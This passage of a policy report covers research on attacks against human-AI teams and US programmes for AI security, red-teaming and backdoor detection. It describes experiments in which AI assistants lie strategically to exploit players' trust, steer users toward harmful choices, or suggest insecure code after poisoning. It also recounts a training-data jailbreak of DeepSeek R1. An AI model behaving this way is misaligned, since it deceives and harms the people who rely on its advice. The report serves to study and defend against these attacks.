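Musaffar and colleagues tried a trust-based attack on people. They had 75 university students, in teams of three, play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team earned the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

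For ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. In the other 15 rounds, it used a model of the players' trust to decide when to lie. When it lied and the team's most accurate player so far was wrong, it backed that player's answer, so the lie looked like agreement with the team's expert.

Scores fell under both versions of the attack, but the fall was statistically clear only for the 13 teams that faced the neural network, not for the 12 that faced the counting model. Teams became suspicious and gave the AI's answers fewer points as its errors mounted, but the researchers concluded that this came only after significant harm. No team worked with an honest AI for all 25 rounds, so tiredness could explain part of the fall, though it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks.

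Unlike trivia players, people who ask an AI for personal advice usually don't find out immediately when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems and an AI assistant. In some groups, the assistant had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. With these manipulative assistants, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases. The paper gives both 28% and 36% as the figure for a neutral assistant. In the emotional cases, the rates were about 42% with manipulative assistants and 13% with a neutral one.

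Few participants commented on signs of a hidden motive. In the financial cases, 13% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant did, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also used established psychological tactics. In the emotional cases, the figures were 8% and 10%. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Still, at least three-quarters of every manipulated group called the assistant helpful. The psychological tactics didn't make the assistant any better at changing decisions, so an attacker may not need much skill.

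*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) suggests why people miss manipulation. Users became wary when a chatbot pried into their lives or flattered them too much, but they often assumed the conversation was normal when they saw no obvious warning sign.

Professional knowledge offers limited protection against a poisoned AI tool. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), researchers poisoned an open code-writing model to suggest insecure code and gave it to ten professional developers. Seven accepted all four planted flaws, including two of the group's four security specialists. With the poisoned tool, 80% of developers used a weak encryption setting, compared with 11% of those who had no AI tool. But the poisoning made little difference in a database task, where 90% of both groups wrote insecure code.

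*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), by a British team that included a Dstl researcher, examines whether more people would help. Seventeen participants watched a drone's view of a virtual landscape and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification, which participants knew could be wrong. When it was wrong and the light was poor, they were right only 43.5% of the time.

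The researchers then combined the answers into simulated groups of eight. A majority vote was right 99% of the time when the AI was right, and 42.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. Voting corrects errors when people make different ones, but here the AI had pushed everyone towards the same error. The participants never spoke to each other, so the study can't show whether a real team would have corrected the mistake by discussing it.

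### The Army Research Office's awards

The Army Research Office, which funds university science for the US Army, paid for the trivia experiment and has since made an award specifically for research on attacks against human-AI teams. An earlier study by the lead researcher on that award, *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, found that trust in an AI teammate could return to its first-mission level by the third mission, even though the teammate had behaved unethically. If trust also recovers after an attack, an enemy could exploit the same AI adviser again.

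The office also partly funded *DASH* (2025), a proposed defence for teams of human analysts, AI agents and ground robots. It is unrelated to the Air Force trials of the same name. The design combines a shared picture of the mission with cyber deception, which uses false information to mislead or expose an intruder.

### What might protect a team

People could form their own view before they see the AI's advice. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that gave its opinion instantly with one that gave it after a delay. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the instant version and 61.1% with the delayed one. Simulated groups of eight reached 74.1% and 100%, respectively. However, the delayed AI was also more accurate, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement.

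This defence adds time to every decision. If forming a view takes 30 seconds, 200 decisions a day take an extra 100 minutes. It also isn't enough by itself, because the trivia players answered alone before they saw the AI's answer and the attack still hurt them.

Independent cross-checks take less effort if people save them for important decisions. In the points model, checking only the tenth decision would cut the damage from 21 to 1. The check has to use information that the attacker doesn't control, and somebody has to know in advance which decisions matter. None of these experiments tested such a check on a working team.

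Baker and colleagues tested another cross-check, software that read participants' brain activity from before they pressed the button and estimated whether each object was a target. In simulated groups of eight, it was right 68.3% of the time when the AI was wrong. That is much better than the vote, but everyone has to wear a cap of electrodes. The researchers did the analysis afterwards, so nobody knows how a crew would react to being told that their brain activity contradicted their answers.

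**Alerts to changed behaviour** would demand little attention if they were accurate. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models the records of the 25 trivia teams, without the questions, and asked whether the AI was behaving maliciously. The best models were right about 82% of the time when they saw five or ten rounds at once. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models could see which answers were right, and that information would have made detection much easier.

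Ordinary models classified every round as harmless when given one round at a time. A model with extra training caught every bad round but raised false alarms on 17.8% of the good ones. Musaffar and colleagues therefore waited for several alarms before accusing the AI, and a threshold of three worked best, with about 78% accuracy. With a 17.8% false-alarm rate, an honest adviser would trigger three false alarms in about 17 rounds on average. A system in daily use would therefore have to discard old alarms, and a patient attacker could stay below the threshold by spacing out the lies. The researchers have not yet tested the alerts on a live team or against an attacker who is trying to avoid them.

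Training takes time away from work but need not slow each decision. None of these experiments tested whether training helps people spot a corrupted adviser. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging, since a general warning that the AI could be wrong did not protect the drone operators, and security expertise did not protect two of the four specialists. Practice with planted errors, followed by feedback, might work better.

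A second adviser would expose some attacks, because the attacker would have to corrupt both to stay hidden. But a person would also have to settle disagreements that no attack caused. If two uncorrupted advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32% of the questions. If both rely on the same model or the same poisoned data, they may give the same wrong answer.

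None of these experiments gave a live team a second adviser. The closest evidence comes from Musaffar and colleagues, who replayed the trivia games to language models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked them to divide the points. The attack lowered the models' scores too. Models that reasoned step by step lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attack.

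## What a sustained national programme would need

GARD and TrojAI have finished, SABER will last 24 months, and an AI Forge project lasts 12. AI systems keep changing after these projects end, so a defence or screen design that worked one year needs retesting the next. A sustained programme would keep the staff, test data and secure rooms together between projects.

The Energy Department could use a sustained national programme now to protect the AI agents that Dille described. For example, the department might want a filter that finds instructions hidden in scientific papers before an agent acts on them.

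### A stated threat and a fair test

The researchers would first need to know which attackers the filter has to stop. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, describes three levels of attacker. A criminal group might have about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. An ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service might have 100 people, a year and $10 million, while a top-priority one could have 1,000 people, several years and almost $1 billion. If nobody states the threat, researchers tend to study whichever attack is easiest to reproduce, and a buyer can't tell whether the defence is good enough.

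Small attackers matter too. Banerjee and Aarne recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Training on the text gave the model a way around its restrictions.

The researchers also need a named user who knows the conditions the filter will work in. If the agents read 10,000 papers a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless papers will produce about 100 false alarms, but researchers who have never spoken to the user might think 1% is an excellent rate.

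Someone who did not build the filter should then test it. Otherwise the developers may judge their own work, which is a weakness of SABER's scoring, or readers may not know who the judges were, as with the DASH plans. NIST, Sandia and two university-run centres ran the sealed tests in TrojAI, IARPA's programme for detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls this arrangement crucial.

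The evaluator also has to renew the test data, since TrojAI's detectors easily overfitted, which means that they became tuned to one round of tests and did less well on new ones. If a team tries 20 versions of a worthless detector on the same 100 models, half of which contain a backdoor, the versions will average about 50% correct, but the best will typically score about 59% by luck. On a fresh set of models, that version would be expected to score 50%. Renewal needs its own budget because good test models became harder to make as AI models grew.

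### Attackers and operators on call

A single red-team exercise measures only how a defence performed at the time. The department will update its agents and attackers will learn about the filter, so a standing red team should keep trying to get hidden instructions past the filter.

Banerjee and Aarne would divide security testing at leading AI companies between two groups, because few people are good at both parts. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's computers, and private security firms would assume that a break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt the model. The private teams would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages with each round. The stage at which the company begins to catch them would show roughly how much protection it needs.

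They would attack a copy of the training system, since damaging a real training run could cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit this makes the exercise less realistic. They are also unsure how to test poisoning that happens early in a model's training, because later training may remove the effect.

A programme needs ordinary users as well as attackers. Without a panel of working operators, researchers study whoever is available, and their findings may not apply to operators. In one Sandia task, wrong AI output hurt online novices but not experts. In the filter example, the panel would be scientists who have to decide what to do with a flagged paper when they want to get on with their work.

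A panel need not take much staff time. If sixty nuclear inspectors each gave two days a year, the total would be 120 working days, about half of one person's working year. They could be divided into three groups of 20, two using different versions of an assistant and one using none, which could reveal large differences between the groups. Detecting small differences would require more people or results combined over several years, which is another reason to keep the panel going.

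### Models, computers and secure rooms

Researchers without access to leading models end up studying older ones. TrojAI could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) among the areas that still need work, and leading models are far bigger than that.

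*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that companies supply models and computing time. In return, they would share the rights to inventions, see results early, and have government-funded researchers work on their problems. These benefits give a company good reason to help develop better defences, but less reason to cooperate with a test that could embarrass it.

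The laboratories also need computers that can run these models on secret data. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, attributes the limited use of the best models in defence to slow purchasing and a shortage of suitable computers. In its advice to the White House science office, MITRE (2025) proposed ready-made computing units that could be running within 12 months of approval, some for open research and others for sensitive or classified work.

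A sustained programme would need classified rooms where people with access to the secret information can examine results alongside people who understand the model. If a weapons designer can tell a company's engineer only that an answer is "bad", the engineer may block too much or too little. MITRE therefore wants a way to vet researchers outside the government. Work that doesn't need a secure room is better done elsewhere, because the room shuts out most of the people who could find a mistake.

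### Staff and an agency that will use the results

A programme with all of this can still fail if its experts leave. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship to bring in young researchers. Some fellows would be doctoral students and recent graduates who spend part of their time at government laboratories. Others would serve fixed terms awarding small, quick grants, and the best of them could later run larger programmes.

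Banerjee and Aarne want to attract established researchers who won't move to Washington or give up their jobs. They suggest an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, programme managers who work one or two days a week, and staff lent by companies for six to 12 months. These measures would widen the choice of candidates, but engineers on loan should help build tools rather than evaluate their own employer's models.

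Finally, some agency has to commit to using the results, or even a successful project may produce only a report. The agency would need to name a responsible official, set aside money for installation and maintenance, and agree on a standard in advance. For example, the Energy Department could promise to install any filter that stops at least 95% of the red team's hidden instructions and raises no more than ten false alarms a day. Developers would then know the target, and the department could refuse a filter that missed it.

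### How a finding reaches a working system

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built from the NNSA's list of warning signs is the clearest case of government findings reaching a commercial AI product. This required no new standard or law because Anthropic wanted the classifier. It's less clear how such findings would reach the products of an unwilling company.

**Test software** can spread a method to people who took no part in the research. Oak Ridge's Lantern, for example, uses the attack toolbox that GARD supported. DARPA also passed GARD tools to the Pentagon, but it hasn't identified in its announcements a military system that became safer as a result.

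Standards reach more organisations, but NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, so publishing it doesn't show that anyone has changed a system. Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write concrete requirements for each of their three levels of attacker. Companies could choose the level that suited them, and government buyers could ask for a specific level.

Purchasing rules can turn voluntary advice into a condition of sale. A contract could require a supplier to pass a sealed test with new data every year, and allow the buyer to withhold payment after a failure. The Pentagon has some bargaining power. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures showing that the potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. However, using purchasing rules to apply findings from the laboratories' AI attacks and team experiments remains mainly a proposal, and documented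 cases are hard to find.

**Interface design** is the natural way for research on trust to reach working tools. Sandia's experiments support telling inspectors how confident an assistant is, but VAL was a simulation, and the published results don't show that the IAEA has changed a working tool because of them. During the Air Force's MASH trial, battle managers' complaints led to software changes, but no public evidence shows that crews now use those versions in operations.

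A finding can also change an organisation. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a team from the National Security Agency used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and essential services. The exercise exposed weak defences and a confused response. The Pentagon then created a joint task force to defend its networks, the forerunner of US Cyber Command. Advocates of AI red teams often cite this exercise, and they naturally choose successful examples. Still, it suggests that demonstrating a dramatic failure to leaders can achieve more than a technical paper.

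### Six proposals compared

The largest proposal with a cost estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It proposes a $250 million pilot to counter "sleeper agents", its name for models with backdoors. Some teams would try to plant backdoors by poisoning data, while others would look for ways to detect and prevent them. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

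A new AI Security Office under the Commerce and Defense departments would run the pilot with fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80% of the money outside the office. The remaining $50 million would be five times the allocation of CAISI, the government's testing centre. IFP argues that TrojAI addressed the right problem, but on too small a scale and without close ties to the leading AI companies. TrojAI's wait for Meta's LLaMA weights before it could study large language models supports this argument.

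IFP's tests of success are weaker because they include the quality of the pilot's surveys and the value of its exercise, which a friendly reviewer could easily praise. A better measure would be how many planted backdoors the defenders found in a sealed test and how often they wrongly flagged clean models. The plan provides for a committee of senior officials and a Pentagon auditor, but it would be stronger with a technical evaluator outside the new office.

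Kraprayoon's three-part plan would be easier to start. The White House science office and NSF would set priorities, DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium with companies and universities, and NSF would run the fellowship. The fellowship and its grants would cost around $40 million a year. Agencies could begin without new money by moving 5–10% of their AI research funds to security, and the fellowship could start at $5–10 million.

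The government has since created AI Forge, which is close to the proposed consortium. But AI Forge excludes the national laboratories, which Kraprayoon expected to do basic research and host fellows. Adding the proposed fellowship, with its laboratory placements, would restore part of that role.

Generous and colleagues instead want the nuclear weapons laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power for many AI agents to search for new threats and defences. They estimate that a promising new idea for breaking a code might take a team of mathematicians a year and $1 million, while AI could generate and test 1,000 ideas for a few hundred dollars. Even if each AI idea is much less likely to work, it may be worth trying them all when checking an answer is cheap.

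The paper also proposes a separate organisation inside the laboratories, protected from old procedures, to try out new ways of working with AI. This could speed up work that now waits for approval from several offices, but it could also weaken checks that exist for good reasons, particularly where nuclear weapons are involved. The paper gives no budget and is mostly about using AI for defence, with less on protecting the AI itself. The factory would need its own defences, because thousands of agents that read each other's work could quickly spread a hidden instruction.

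Banerjee and Aarne offer the most practical timetable for a red team. The team would begin with one or two willing companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from developers with large federal contracts. The other parts of their plan are the NIST standards, a centre where companies and intelligence agencies share warnings, and three new research programmes on finding tampered models, securing the computers used to train models, and controlling models that might be compromised. They don't estimate the total cost.

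In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked possible work instead of designing one programme. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop in which 14 people scored the options. Seven more experts judged how hard each option would be to carry out. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance. For cost-effectiveness, the top option was a shared library of security tools and advice, followed by specifications for top-level red-teaming.

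With so few scorers, small differences in rank mean little. Three members of the research team also work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and Irregular staff helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this and was independently reviewed. Even so, red-teaming's high ranking is stronger evidence when combined with the record of failed defences than on its own.

MITRE's advice is the broadest. It proposes Federal Frontier Labs, partnerships that would adapt commercial models and train specialised ones on government data for science, defence and intelligence. It also proposes a network of assurance laboratories to test AI for particular sectors, such as medicine or transport. It wants continuous red-teaming and more sharing of incidents, including through its own ATLAS database of attacks on AI. MITRE, which runs several contract research centres, suggests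 that such centres and the national laboratories help to lead the effort.

A dash in the table means that there is no overall figure.

| Proposal | Main scope | Cost | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Hidden sabotage of leading models | $250 million pilot, then several billion dollars | New office under Commerce and Defense |
| Kraprayoon | Model behaviour, secure hardware and AI agents | About $40 million a year for the fellowship and its grants | White House science office, NSF and DARPA |
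| Generous and colleagues | AI searches for threats and defences | – | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Tampering with leading models | – | Intelligence agencies, NIST, Homeland Security and research agencies |
| Gekker and colleagues | 18 priorities across AI security | – | Different bodies for each |
| MITRE | Government AI research, testing and security | – | Public-private laboratories |

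All six proposals largely neglect human-AI teaming. None of the 18 priorities is about whether people trust AI advice too much, and none of the plans makes a panel of working operators a main component. MITRE's assurance laboratories come closest, because they would have simulations of real missions in which such a panel could work. The NSCAI commissioners had wanted the national laboratories to lead a sustained effort on human-AI teaming.

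The best starting point would be Banerjee and Aarne's small red-team pilot, plus a separate evaluator and an operator panel. It could show within a year or two whether companies will cooperate and whether the findings change anything. A government that began with IFP's larger office would have to recruit up to 200 people before it knew either.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISSI permanently in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The six-year total would be $120 million, less than half the cost of IFP's pilot.

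The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman also supports a higher figure, so the amount could still change. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in separate bills.

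The committee approved several related bills on the same day. One would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that provides computing power and data to researchers and students outside the big companies. Others would direct NIST to set up a voluntary system for tracking flaws in AI and NSF to support training for people who build trustworthy AI. These bills would help with access, shared knowledge and staff, but none of those Roll Call described is about how well people work with AI.

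Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs have proposed the ATOMIC Act, under which Energy Department laboratories would test advanced AI models for nuclear risks before public release. A permanent team would do this work, which now depends on agreements with companies. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill defines advanced AI as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would apply to developers that had used enormous computing power or had invested $2 billion in AI over five years.

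These limits spare small companies, but they could miss a dangerous model. A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a more powerful one. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said DeepSeek had done this. The laboratories would therefore need permission to test some smaller models that showed worrying abilities, whatever their cost.

### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that a government laboratory is the right place for this work when companies have most of the expertise and computing power. Supporters of a national programme partly agree. Kraprayoon writes that much of the critical expertise is now in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies, and Generous and colleagues say the laboratories' present effort is too small to prevent strategic surprises. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 White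 House memo told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.

Companies have too little reason to pay for some of this work. Each extra layer of protection costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country, according to Gekker and colleagues. A company also can't independently judge its own model. These are good reasons for laboratories to do testing, classified work and experiments with operators. They need access to a leading model for this, but they don't have to build one. The case for MITRE's plan to train specialised models is weaker, because that would require the same scarce engineers and chips that companies need. The plan makes most sense where the government has data that no company may see.

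Programmes have also moved too slowly. TrojAI held its first meeting for bidders in February 2019, when the main worry was image recognition. It could not start work on large language models until 2023. SABER's first known contract came 11 months after its launch.

Kraprayoon proposes using prizes, quick grants and "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many federal purchasing rules. The memo cites an earlier NSF scheme in which reviewers linked more than 10% of quick grants to transformative results. Without the figure for ordinary grants, this doesn't show that the quick ones did better.

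Faster contracts would not suit all of the work. Gekker and colleagues estimate that protecting a company from the most capable governments would take at least five years, even with official help. A sensible programme would therefore keep its evaluator, secure rooms and staff for years but change its research problems often. A university could then develop a new filter under a six-month contract and have it evaluated with a test that NIST had already been improving for years.

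Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. If the results are classified, outsiders can't find errors in them, and officials can hide a failure by calling it sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the red team's results but sharing anonymized lessons among the participating companies. IFP proposes setting a schedule in advance for declassifying tools and data, and sending Congress an unclassified technical report each year.

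Neither arrangement would let an independent scientist repeat a test. The programme could at least publish the numbers. If a red team corrupted 12 of 20 copies of a training system, Congress could learn this, along with how much time and what access the team had, without learning how the team did it. A second cleared team from another institution could repeat some of the tests. A legal duty to publish would help, since a White House official has already told CAISSI to stop releasing some reports.

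Much of the work doesn't need secrecy. TrojAI released test data and ran a public leaderboard, although fewer outside researchers took part than its managers had hoped. Sandia could use invented seals and online volunteers to study trust in a nuclear inspection assistant. Most research on human-AI teams could stay open, with classified trials reserved for real missions and equipment.

The remaining objection is that no programme can last if each administration changes its budget and purpose. CAISSI has had three names in three years, and critics accuse the Energy Department of moving research money to the Genesis Mission. Congress also disrupts programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal 2025 was the armed forces' first full year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly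 holds spending at the previous level and usually blocks new programmes. The committee argues that progress depends on steady funding and that "one-time infusions of cash" are not enough.

Gekker and colleagues recommend bipartisan support, multi-year funding, and a governing body that can outlast a change of president. The six-year House bill would be a start. Long commitments can also keep a bad programme running, so Congress should tie renewal to results from the independent evaluator.

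IFP wants the money held in a single account that several agencies draw from. This would be simpler to manage, but one unfavourable budget could end the whole programme. Separate budgets at NIST, the Energy Department and the Pentagon would be safer from cuts, though each agency might then expect another to pay for dull work such as renewing test data. If cuts do come, the evaluator and its data should be cut last. A sponsor can hire a new red team within months, but without the old tests nobody can tell whether systems got safer during the gap.
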